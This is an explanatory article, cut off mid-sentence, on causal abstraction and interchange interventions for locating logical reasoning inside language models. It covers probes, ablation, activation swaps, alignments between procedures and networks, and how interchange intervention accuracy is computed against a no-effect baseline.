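# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: locating logical reasoning inside language models

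## Language models, logical tasks and the question of where reasoning happens

An interchange intervention is an experiment in which a researcher runs a neural network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the network's procedure predicts. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such results justify the claim that the network carries out the hypothesized procedure. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain an AI model's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers use these tools on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model that solves a logical problem applies the problem's rules and, if so, where in the network.

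*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the field to cognitive science. A scientist can describe a mind by its biochemistry, by its observable behaviour or, at a level between the two, by its algorithm. A neural network has the same levels, except that its lowest level is completely open. Anyone with the model's files can print out every number in it, though the numbers by themselves explain almost nothing.

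Logical problems suit this kind of work because the correct procedure is short enough to write down. Take this one:

> Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to illustrate RuleTaker, a dataset of short English problems. Each gives facts, rules and a question to be answered True, False or Unknown. To solve this one by logic, a system has to find the fact about Harry, find the rule about tall people, determine that the fact meets the rule's condition, and give Harry the property in the rule's conclusion. Models do well on such problems. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, answered 96 per cent of unseen problems correctly after extra training on the dataset. This result does not show whether the model went through those four steps. Seeing how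 to find out requires a rough understanding of what happens between the text and the answer.

### From text to answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and mark counts as one token, the Harry problem has thirteen:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
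| Token | Harry | is | tall | . | Tall | people | are | round | . | Is | Harry | round | ? |

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers (twelve in the small GPT-2), and each layer adds something to it. The running vector at a position is the *residual stream*, and its state at one layer for one token is an *activation*. A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

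$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ stands for the vectors at all positions together. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the components along the way. Whatever one component adds remains available to later layers, unless some later component cancels it.

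After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the Harry problem, the answer therefore comes from position 13, the question mark, so any information the answer depends on has to reach that position.

The attention heads do the transport. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for each position $j$ that it may draw on, and adds a weighted sum to the stream at $i$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the sum is

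$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W$$

Here $x_j$ is the previous layer's output vector at position $j$, and $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies from that vector. The attention weights depend on the content of the vectors, so a head at the question mark can give nearly all its weight to "round" in one problem and to "tall" in another. An MLP processes each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply factual knowledge.

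### Why information moves only from left to right

The condition $j \le i$ under the sum makes a model left-to-right. A head at position 8, for example, can draw only on positions 1 to 8. This restriction is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the right answer instead of predicting it. Some models lack the restriction. In BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many early experiments, every position can draw on the tokens both before and after it.

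In the Harry problem, the activations at "tall" in position 3 are therefore the same whatever rule follows, so the model cannot match fact and rule there. It can do so at position 5 at the earliest. The conclusion "round" enters at position 8, and no computation that depends on the question can happen before position 10. The model could reach the answer True either by working out at position 8 or 9, before the question appears, that Harry is round, or by storing fact and rule separately and combining them at the question mark.

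Depth also restricts the flow of information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in layer 3 can draw on earlier tokens only in the state they have reached at that depth. If position 8 computes an intermediate result in layer 9, layer 5 at position 13 cannot use it. A change to an activation before the final position can therefore reach the answer only through heads in later layers. No such heads remain after the last layer, so a swap at its output, anywhere but at the final token, has no effect on the answer in any left-to-right model, however the model reasons. Part of the decline that appears when researchers repeat a swap at successively deeper layers is therefore due to the architecture alone.

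### What a correct answer leaves open

If a model answers True to the Harry problem, it may have applied the rule, or it may have relied on "Harry", "tall" and "round" appearing close together and on True being the usual answer to such problems. One way to tell these apart is to change the second sentence to "Short people are round", which makes the correct answer Unknown and leaves the word association mostly unchanged. But that pair of problems tests for only one shortcut, and there may be many others.

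In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a space of artificial problems, each with facts, rules and a True-or-False query, using adjectives that carry no meaning in the task. They drew problems from this space in two ways. The first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The second assigns truth values first and then picks facts and rules that fit them. Either method can produce any problem in the space. The researchers trained a separate BERT model on problems from each method.

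| Training problems | Test problems | 2 steps of reasoning | 6 steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Truth values first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Truth values first | Truth values first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Truth values first | Rules first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Applying the rules gives the right answer however the problems are sampled, so these models had learned something else. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the models relied partly on the number of rules. More rules make any given statement more likely to follow, and in the rules-first set the answer was True more than half the time once a problem had over 40 rules. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one step of deduction. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT's architecture was not the obstacle.

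Better tests caught the problem here without anyone looking inside the model, but passing one test did not guarantee passing the next. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of both kinds, it scored at least 95.6 per cent at every depth on the mixture, but only 55.2 per cent on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second method.

The answers of models newer and larger than BERT also depend on more than the rules. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), models including Qwen3-32B had to infer an ordering, such as US states by population, from comparisons in the prompt. They did worse when the prompt reversed the real order than when it matched it, though accuracy on the reversed problems recovered when the models could reason at length before answering. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025)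 reviews earlier evidence of the same bias in syllogisms, where models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed. The Harry problem avoids this bias, because general knowledge gives no reason to think that tall people are round, but word association can still influence the answer.

### Reading out, removing and swapping

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for the Harry problem, a researcher would run the model on thousands of similar problems, record the activation at the question mark in some layer, and train the classifier to predict whether the fact meets the rule's condition. If it predicts well on new problems, the activation contains information about the match, but the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare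 this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. A probe can also rely on a different property that correlates with the intended one. On Zhang's problems, for example, a probe for "the query follows from the rules" could score above chance by detecting how many rules there are.

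*Ablation* goes further because it interferes with the computation. The researcher replaces an activation to remove its information and observes how the answer changes. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the usual replacements are a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, or the activation from a run on a noisy version of the input. Chauhan and colleagues use zeros in two tests. They first zero out the activations of certain tokens to test whether those tokens are necessary, then zero out all the others to test whether those tokens are sufficient.

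Ablation results are hard to interpret, partly because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. A wrong answer may therefore have more to do with the unfamiliar input than with the missing information. Other components can also compensate for a loss, which makes an important site look unimportant. Even a clean result doesn't show what information the site carried. If blanking out "Tall" at position 5 makes the answer wrong, the answer depended on something at that site, but this could be the rule's condition, the fact that a new sentence starts there, or something nobody has thought of.

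A *swap*, the short name for an interchange intervention, replaces the activation with one from a different run. The input whose run the researcher alters is the *base input*, and the input that supplies the activation is the *source input*. For the Harry problem the two could be:

- base: "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" (True)
- source: "Harry is tall. Short people are round. Is Harry round?" (Unknown)

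The base and source inputs differ only at position 5. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation at that position in one layer, for example layer 3, then runs the model on the base and puts the saved vector in the same place. All later computation uses the altered state. If that site carries the rule's condition, and if the model later checks the condition against the fact, the answer should change from True to Unknown. The researcher repeats this over many pairs and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer.

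The model itself produces the swapped-in vector on ordinary text, so the vector is much less likely to be unusual than a vector of zeros, though the combination of the two runs may still be unusual. More importantly, the hypothesis has to predict a particular new answer. Damage alone would not reliably change the answer from True to Unknown on this pair and from Unknown to True when the base and source are reversed.

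A failed swap is harder to interpret. If the answer stays True, position 5 may never have held the condition in a form the model uses, or perhaps heads in the first three layers had already copied the condition elsewhere and the model used the copy.

### What "where" can mean

That last possibility shows why the question "where does the model apply the rule?" needs to be more exact. An answer has to give both a layer and a token position, because each layer has a separate activation for every token. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) provides an example from grammar, using GPT-2 models that had to predict a marker agreeing with the subject of a sentence. Swapping activations at the subject's position changed the prediction up to about layer 3. After that, the swaps that changed it were at the last token before the marker. The information followed a path through layers and positions,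 and a researcher who swapped only at the subject in layer 8 would have missed it.

The place can also be a single attention head. Millière and Buckner describe *induction heads*, which match the current token to a similar earlier one and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head matches the second "cat" to the first and makes "sat" more likely. These heads could do some of the matching between "tall" in Harry's fact and "Tall" in the rule. They could serve a model that only associates words just as well, so finding one active on logical problems would not show which procedure it is part of.

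Finally, the place can be a direction inside one activation. Individual numbers in a vector often take part in several unrelated concepts, so the quantity of interest may be a combination of numbers. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (4, 0) in the base run and (3, 5) in the source run, and the model stores the rule's condition in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. Copying the whole vector would change both. To swap only the condition, the researcher combines the source's sum, 8, with the base's difference, 4. This gives the vector (6, 2), and neither of its numbers appears in either run. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers don't know in advance which combination matters.

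Finding one such direction also does not rule out others. Researchers found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to decline a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may represent refusal in other structures, across several layers and components, that nobody has yet identified.

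## Causal abstraction: stating a reasoning procedure as a hypothesis

A swap can test a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts the answer the swap will produce. For the Harry problem, it was enough to say informally that the model keeps the rule's condition at one site and later compares it with the fact. To make predictions for thousands of pairs of inputs, a researcher needs an explicit procedure and a standard for how closely the network must follow it. Causal abstraction provides both by treating the procedure and the much larger network as causal models and defining when the procedure is a faithful simplification of the network.

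### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a *mechanism* for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. Geiger and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\Sigma, \{F_X\}_{X \in \mathbf{V}})$$

where $\Sigma$ lists the variables $\mathbf{V}$ with their possible values, and $F_X$ is the mechanism of variable $X$. The models here are deterministic and contain no loops, so the input determines everything else.

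Suppose that the text of a Harry problem may or may not contain each of three sentences. Let $p$ be 1 if it contains "Harry is tall" and 0 if not, and let $q$ and $r$ do the same for "Tall people are round" and "Harry is round". The question is again whether Harry is round, with 1 for True and 0 for Unknown. One procedure first checks whether the rule applies, then whether the text states the conclusion outright:

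$$X = p \text{ AND } q, \qquad \text{answer} = X \text{ OR } r$$

An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. If the text contains none of the three sentences, the answer is 0. Setting $X$ to 1 changes the answer to 1, although $p$ and $q$ are still 0, because the rest of the procedure runs as if the rule had applied.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the formulas that compute each layer's activations from those of the layer before. A swap is an intervention that sets some of these activations to the values they have in the source run.

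### Two procedures with the same answers

A second procedure for the same problem uses two intermediate variables:

$$U = p \text{ OR } r, \qquad V = q \text{ OR } r, \qquad \text{answer} = U \text{ AND } V$$

Few people would reason this way, but a network has no reason to prefer the more natural route. The two procedures agree on every input:

| $p, q, r$ | $X$ | Answer of procedure 1 | $U$ | $V$ | Answer of procedure 2 |
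|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing answers cannot distinguish the two procedures, however many problems are tested, but a single swap can. For example, the base can be (0, 0, 1), a text that says only that Harry is round, and the source can be (0, 0, 0), a text with none of the sentences. In procedure 1, $X$ is 0 in both runs, so copying its source value into the base run leaves the answer at 1. In procedure 2, $U$ is 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run, so copying its source value gives 0 AND 1, and the answer changes to 0.

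If a researcher makes this swap at some site in a network and the answer drops to 0, the site does not hold $X$. If the answer stays at 1, the site does not hold $U$, but it may not hold $X$ either, because a site that plays no part in the task would also leave the answer at 1. A second pair fills this gap:

| Base | Source | Answer before the swap | After swapping $X$ | After swapping $U$ | After swapping $V$ |
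|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only swapping $X$ changes the second answer from 0 to 1. Most pairs are less informative than these two, because swapping $X$ and swapping $U$ give the same answer on 44 of the 64 ordered pairs of base and source that the eight inputs form.

### Pairing variables with sites

The swaps in the table are interventions on procedures. To make the corresponding swaps in a network, a researcher has to choose an *alignment* between the procedure's variables and sites in the network. The alignment has two parts. The first assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables. These sets don't overlap, and low-level variables outside them are left out of the analysis. The second part translates the activations at each site into values of the matching high-level variable.

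Running the procedure and the network on the same input determines the translation for the intermediate variables, so the researcher doesn't have to invent one. The activation at the site counts as whatever value $X$ has in that run. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of $X$, the site can't be carrying $X$, and Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction fails for that alignment.

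A procedure $H$ is a *constructive abstraction* of a network $N$ under an alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Solve gives the values that all its variables then take. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into a state of the procedure, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the procedure. The alignment determines both functions. For the equation to hold, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the procedure with it.

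For swaps, this becomes a condition that an experiment can check. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, stated it for a variable $X$ and a site $L$ in essentially this form:

$$H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and every source } s$$

The left side is the procedure's answer on the base input when $X$ is set to the value it has on the source input. The right side is the network's answer on the base input when the site is set to the activation it has on the source input. The two answers must be equal for every pair of base and source inputs.

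Their example is a network that adds three digits, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at some site and then adds $z$. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base run's value at that site with the source run's value should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so testing this one variable on every pair of base and source inputs takes a million swaps.

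A procedure with several intermediate variables must also pass swaps that set more than one of them, possibly from different sources. A complete test of procedure 2 includes separate sources for $U$ and $V$, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. Geiger and colleagues ran such a test on a small network whose weights they had set by hand. The network's input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The procedure they tested computes whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree.

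In one example, the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. Copying the four neurons that hold the result for the second pair from the source into the base changes the answer to True, as the procedure predicts. With 81 possible inputs, there are 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources. A check in code showed that the network and the procedure agree under every intervention in the test.

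### Why the definition is strict

This way of comparing two causal models predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) studied when a coarse model and a detailed model can both be causal descriptions of the same system, as temperature and the motion of molecules are for a gas. Their example of failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments gave contradictory results because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount while one raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it, so no model with total cholesterol as its only cause can predict both results.

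A proposed variable in a network can fail for the same reason. If it assigns one value to two activations that later layers process differently, swaps that should be equivalent will produce different outputs.

Rubenstein and colleagues called their criterion an *exact transformation*. It requires that intervening and then translating give the same probabilities as translating and then intervening, for every permitted intervention. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that this criterion is too weak, for two reasons. It compares probabilities, so a convenient choice of distribution over the inputs can hide a real difference between the models. It also lets the modeller choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states, which can also hide differences.

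They proposed a series of stricter definitions that end in constructive abstraction, in which the translation of states determines the translation of interventions and every high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables. The matching condition keeps this strictness because it must hold for each base and source separately, so a procedure that fails on some of them fails the condition under any choice of distribution.

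Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows why a swap has to cover a whole site. Ninety-nine voters see some combination of two advertisements and then vote. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, which works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. But making voter 3 vote yes has no obvious counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes. Copying half the numbers at a site creates the same problem, so they translate only interventions that cover complete sites.

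### What an exact match establishes

If the condition holds for every base and source, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the site encodes the variable's value and has the same causal role as the variable. That is, it combines the same inputs and contributes to the answer in the same way. Other methods can miss either property.

Their paper gives an example of a small network in which a probe finds a value that plays no part in computing the output. The network has three inputs and three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last input. The output depends only on the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, but replacing that unit's value with its value from another input would leave the answer unchanged, so the hypothesis that the network adds in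 two steps would fail.

Measures of importance have the opposite weakness. In another of their networks, one unit adds the first two inputs, another adds the last two, and the output is the total. For the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2, the total is 14. Integrated gradients, a method that divides the output among the parts that produced it, correctly gives each unit a score of 7, but the scores don't show which unit adds which numbers. Swapping in values from a source input does distinguish the units. With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source, swapping the first unit changes the total to 2 + 7 = 9, while swapping the second leaves it at 14.

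A network can match a procedure exactly even if it is wired differently. In the adding network, the site for $x + y$ may also receive input from $z$, and its activation may correlate with $z$. If every swap still gives the predicted sum, the answer doesn't depend on any information the site carries about $z$. A procedure with three or four arrows can therefore summarize a network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

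The conclusion covers only the inputs in the test and the activations they produce. A vector that no input ever produces has no translation, so the theory does not predict what happens if someone inserts it. A model that matches one procedure may also match a different one.

### Partial matches

Trained networks rarely match a procedure exactly. Geiger and colleagues did not expect theirs to, because training is approximate and even their best model made mistakes. A match can fail even without a swap. If the base and the source are the same input, copying the activation changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer must equal the procedure's. GPT-2 small got some of the unseen RuleTaker problems wrong, so a procedure that always gives the right answer cannot be an exact abstraction of it across those problems, whatever the network computes internally.

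The theory deals with this by grading the match. Geiger and colleagues define *approximate* abstraction by a score with three adjustable parts:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]$$

Sim measures how close the two results of an intervention are, $P$ determines how often each intervention occurs, and $\mathbb{S}$ combines the similarity scores into one number, for example by averaging. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual metric for swaps, is the average of scores that are 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't.

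These choices can change the conclusion. In one of their examples, the detailed model adds two whole numbers and the coarse model adds only multiples of ten. If the coarse model rounds each number down before adding, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45 per cent of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst case is 10. An earlier definition by Beckers and others used the worst case. Someone who wants a general description of a model might accept the average, but someone relying on the description for safety might not.

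The two procedures show that an average can be misleading. Suppose a network carries out procedure 2, and a researcher tests the site of $U$ for the variable $X$. The hypothesis is wrong, but its predictions are correct on 44 of the 64 pairs (69 per cent). For a site with no influence on the answer, they are correct on 52 pairs (81 per cent), because most swaps of $X$ should leave the answer unchanged.

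In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used a different measure for their experiments on sentences with quantifiers and negation. They searched for the largest set of inputs within which every swap, in either direction, gave the predicted answer. They also required the set to include at least one swap that was predicted to change the answer, which rules out sites with no influence on the answer. The abstraction is exact within such a set, and they claimed nothing about inputs outside it.

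When the researcher in the example tests the site of $U$ for $X$, the largest such set contains only two of the eight inputs, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Its small size is a much better warning than the figure of 69 per cent. But an exact match on a narrow set can mean little. In both inputs $q$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, so "$p$ AND $q$" and "$p$ OR $r$" both reduce to $p$, and the match is perfect because the two hypotheses no longer differ. A large set is stronger evidence, provided its inputs vary enough to separate the procedures.

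### One theory for many methods

The 2021 paper applied constructive abstraction to whole activations. *Causal Abstraction* (final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) extends the theory to quantities that share the same neurons, like the sum and difference in the earlier two-number activation. An ordinary intervention sets whole variables to constants, so it cannot change one of these quantities and keep the other. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the activation in new coordinates, one for each quantity, intervene on one coordinate, and convert the result back to the original coordinates.

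The new coordinates must behave like separate parts, so setting two of them must give the same result in either order, and setting one twice must leave only the second value. Attention heads and perpendicular directions in an activation both meet these conditions. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of coordinates open because, although some researchers believe directions are enough, others have found networks that store information in ways no set of directions captures.

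The paper also expresses most of the field's methods in these terms. Each corresponds to a different high-level model:

| Method | What the researcher does | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural explanation | Fits a simple model to the network's inputs and outputs | An input and an output |
| Causal mediation analysis | Measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component | An input, the component and an output |
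| Ablation | Removes the information at a site | An input, an on/off variable for the removal, and an output |
| Interchange interventions on a reasoning procedure | Swaps the site of each intermediate variable | The procedure, with all its variables |

These methods differ in how much they can reveal about reasoning. A behavioural explanation compares only inputs and outputs, so it gives procedures 1 and 2 the same score. Ablation changes the network's internals, but its high-level model has no variable for the removed concept. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it can therefore help determine whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Only the last kind of model can include a variable such as $X$ or $U$.

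The theory also covers *activation steering*, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. Steering can push activations to values that no input produces, or change a part that has the same value on every input. Swapping that part's value between inputs would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that successful swaps give a researcher some control over the network, but that controlling it successfully does not show how it reasons.

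## How to run and score a swap of activations

An exact match must hold for every pair of base and source inputs. A language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so researchers swap activations on a sample of pairs and report how often the model's answers agree with the procedure's. Badly chosen pairs can lead researchers to assign the wrong variable to a site, and a swap that changes nothing can still produce a fairly high agreement rate.

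### The experiment step by step

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model solving the Harry problem stores the rule's condition somewhere and later compares it with the fact. The test goes as follows:

1. Write down the procedure and pick the variable to test. Here the procedure answers True if the fact meets the rule's condition and the question asks about its conclusion, and Unknown otherwise. The variable is the condition.
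2. Write pairs of base and source inputs that differ only in that variable, such as "Tall people are round" and "Short people are round".
3. Run the model on both inputs without altering anything, and keep the pair if both answers are correct.
4. Choose a site, for example the output of layer 3 at position 5.
5. Save the activation at that site in the source run.
6. Run the model on the base input with the saved activation in its place.
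7. Work out the procedure's answer for the base input with the variable set to its source value, and check whether the model gives that answer.

The researcher repeats this for every pair and every site of interest. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the 13 tokens of the Harry problem give 156 sites for whole activations. Testing 500 pairs therefore takes 78,000 altered runs and 1,000 ordinary ones. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with whole residual-stream activations and moving to single heads or MLPs once the rough location is clear.

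Step 3 excludes errors on the source as well as on the base. If the model has processed the source's rule incorrectly, the saved activation may hold the wrong condition, and the swap can fail even at the right site.

The filter can also hide a model's poor accuracy. A model that guesses among three answers gets both inputs right in one pair out of nine, so the filter would keep about 100 of 900 pairs, and the model would have answered every input in those pairs correctly. The accuracy before filtering therefore has to appear beside the result. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), a study of if-then-else rules, analysed only models that scored at least 85 per cent on the base problems.

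In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, this accuracy varies widely with the task. GPT-2 small correctly completed 92 per cent of the sentences about who gave what to whom, but correctly answered only 6 per cent of some simple four-choice questions. Gemma-2 2B answered all of those questions correctly. Because GPT-2 small so rarely gets the four-choice questions right, swaps on them could not show where it works out the answer.

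### Inputs that differ in one variable

Each of these edits to "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" changes one part of the logic and one token:

| What changes | New sentence | Position of the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | Harry is short. | 3 | Unknown |
| The rule's condition | Short people are round. | 5 | Unknown |
| The rule's consequent | Tall people are kind. | 8 | Unknown |
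| The queried property | Is Harry kind? | 12 | Unknown |

The replacement must have as many tokens as the original. If the model splits the new consequent into two tokens, the question mark moves from position 13 to 14, and a swap at position 13 puts the last word's activation where the question mark's should be. Mueller and colleagues avoided this by using only names that form a single token in every model they tested.

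The choice of edit also limits what a swap can detect. If the two prompts differ only in the rule's condition, the activations at position 3 are identical in both runs, because position 3 comes before the rule. Swapping them changes nothing, even if the model depends on the fact.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored the swaps by logit difference, a measure explained below, they found only one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

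If the source differs from the base in several ways, a result can have several explanations. In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, the base is "Dave is nice. If Dave is nice then he is happy." and the source is "Ram is cool. If Ram is cool then he is great." They replace the activation at "happy" with the one at "great", then ask the model whether Dave is great. In a deep layer, the activation at "great" may also contain information about Ram and about being cool. If the model does not answer True, the site may no longer carry the consequent, or it may carry the consequent tied to the wrong person. A source that kept Dave and "nice" and changed only "happy" would avoid this ambiguity.

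Even when the texts differ in one word, a harder problem remains, because all four edits in the table change the answer as well as the logic. If a swap at the question mark turns True into Unknown, the site might hold the changed part of the problem, the result of matching the fact to the rule, or just the output word "Unknown".

Thavarasa and Sukumar designed their inputs to separate a condition from an answer. Their base prompt contains the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight solved examples and a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". They combined two versions of the rule with two kinds of number to get three sources. With 8 and 3 as the numbers, a swap into the base run should produce these answers:

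| Rule in the source | Number in the source | If the site has no influence | If it holds whether the number is above 5 | If it holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 3 | dog | cat | cat |
| Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 8 | dog | dog | cat |
| Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 3 | dog | cat | dog |

Only a swap from either of the two sources with the reversed rule can distinguish the hypotheses. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the answer after a swap at the last token in layers 20 to 22 followed the source's condition. With the reversed rule, a source number above 5 left the answer unchanged, while a number of 5 or less changed it at least 97 per cent of the time. From layer 23 on, the pattern was the opposite, so the site held the answer word there.

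The researchers would have missed this change if they had used only the original rule. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, that source changed at least 95 per cent of answers from layer 23 onwards, but the reversed rules showed that the answer word took over only at layer 30.

### The no-effect baseline

Let $y_i$ be the model's answer on pair $i$ after the swap, $\hat{y}_i$ the answer the procedure predicts, and $b_i$ the model's answer on the base input before the swap. Then

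$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i], \qquad \text{baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[b_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A swap without any effect leaves $y_i$ equal to $b_i$ on every pair, so its IIA is exactly the baseline.

The baseline is above zero whenever the procedure predicts that some answers will stay the same. For instance, if the text says Harry is kind, changing "Tall people are round" to "Short people are round" leaves the answer at Unknown. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are like this and the model answers every base problem correctly. A swap that does nothing then matches the prediction on those 40 pairs and scores 40 per cent.

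| Effect of the swap | Correct among 40 pairs with no predicted change | Correct among 60 pairs with a predicted change | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| The model guesses among three answers | about 13 | about 20 | about 33% |
| It transfers the variable in half the pairs | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| It transfers the variable in every pair | 40 | 60 | 100% |

Here, an IIA of 70 per cent is halfway between the score for no effect and a perfect score. If the expected answer had stayed the same for 70 of the 100 pairs, a site where the swap has no effect would also score 70 per cent. Chauhan and colleagues report IIA for each layer without this no-effect baseline, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

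Subtracting the baseline and rescaling helps, but the score still mixes two kinds of error. A swap that gets 30 of the 40 unchanged pairs right and 40 of the other 60 also scores 70 per cent, even though it changed 10 answers that should have stayed the same. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups is clearer.

The pairs with predicted changes should include changes in both directions. If every predicted change is from True to Unknown, a swap that makes the model answer Unknown to everything gets all 60 right without transferring the condition. Exchanging base and source in half the pairs makes their predicted change Unknown to True, so such a swap would get those pairs wrong.

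On unfiltered problems, a model's ordinary accuracy can limit how high its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) goes. An IIA of 60 per cent may be about as good as possible for a model that solves 62 per cent of the problems, but it would be poor for one that solves 96 per cent.

Some studies count only how often a swap changes the answer, so a swap that merely disrupts the model may score above zero. Thavarasa and Sukumar measured this effect by inserting activations from unrelated problems, which changed about 4 per cent of answers in Gemma-3-4B.

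### Measuring partial effects

IIA treats a swap that almost changes the answer like one that does nothing. Graded measures use the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called *logits*, or the probabilities computed from them. The *logit difference* (LD) is one answer's logit minus another's, for example

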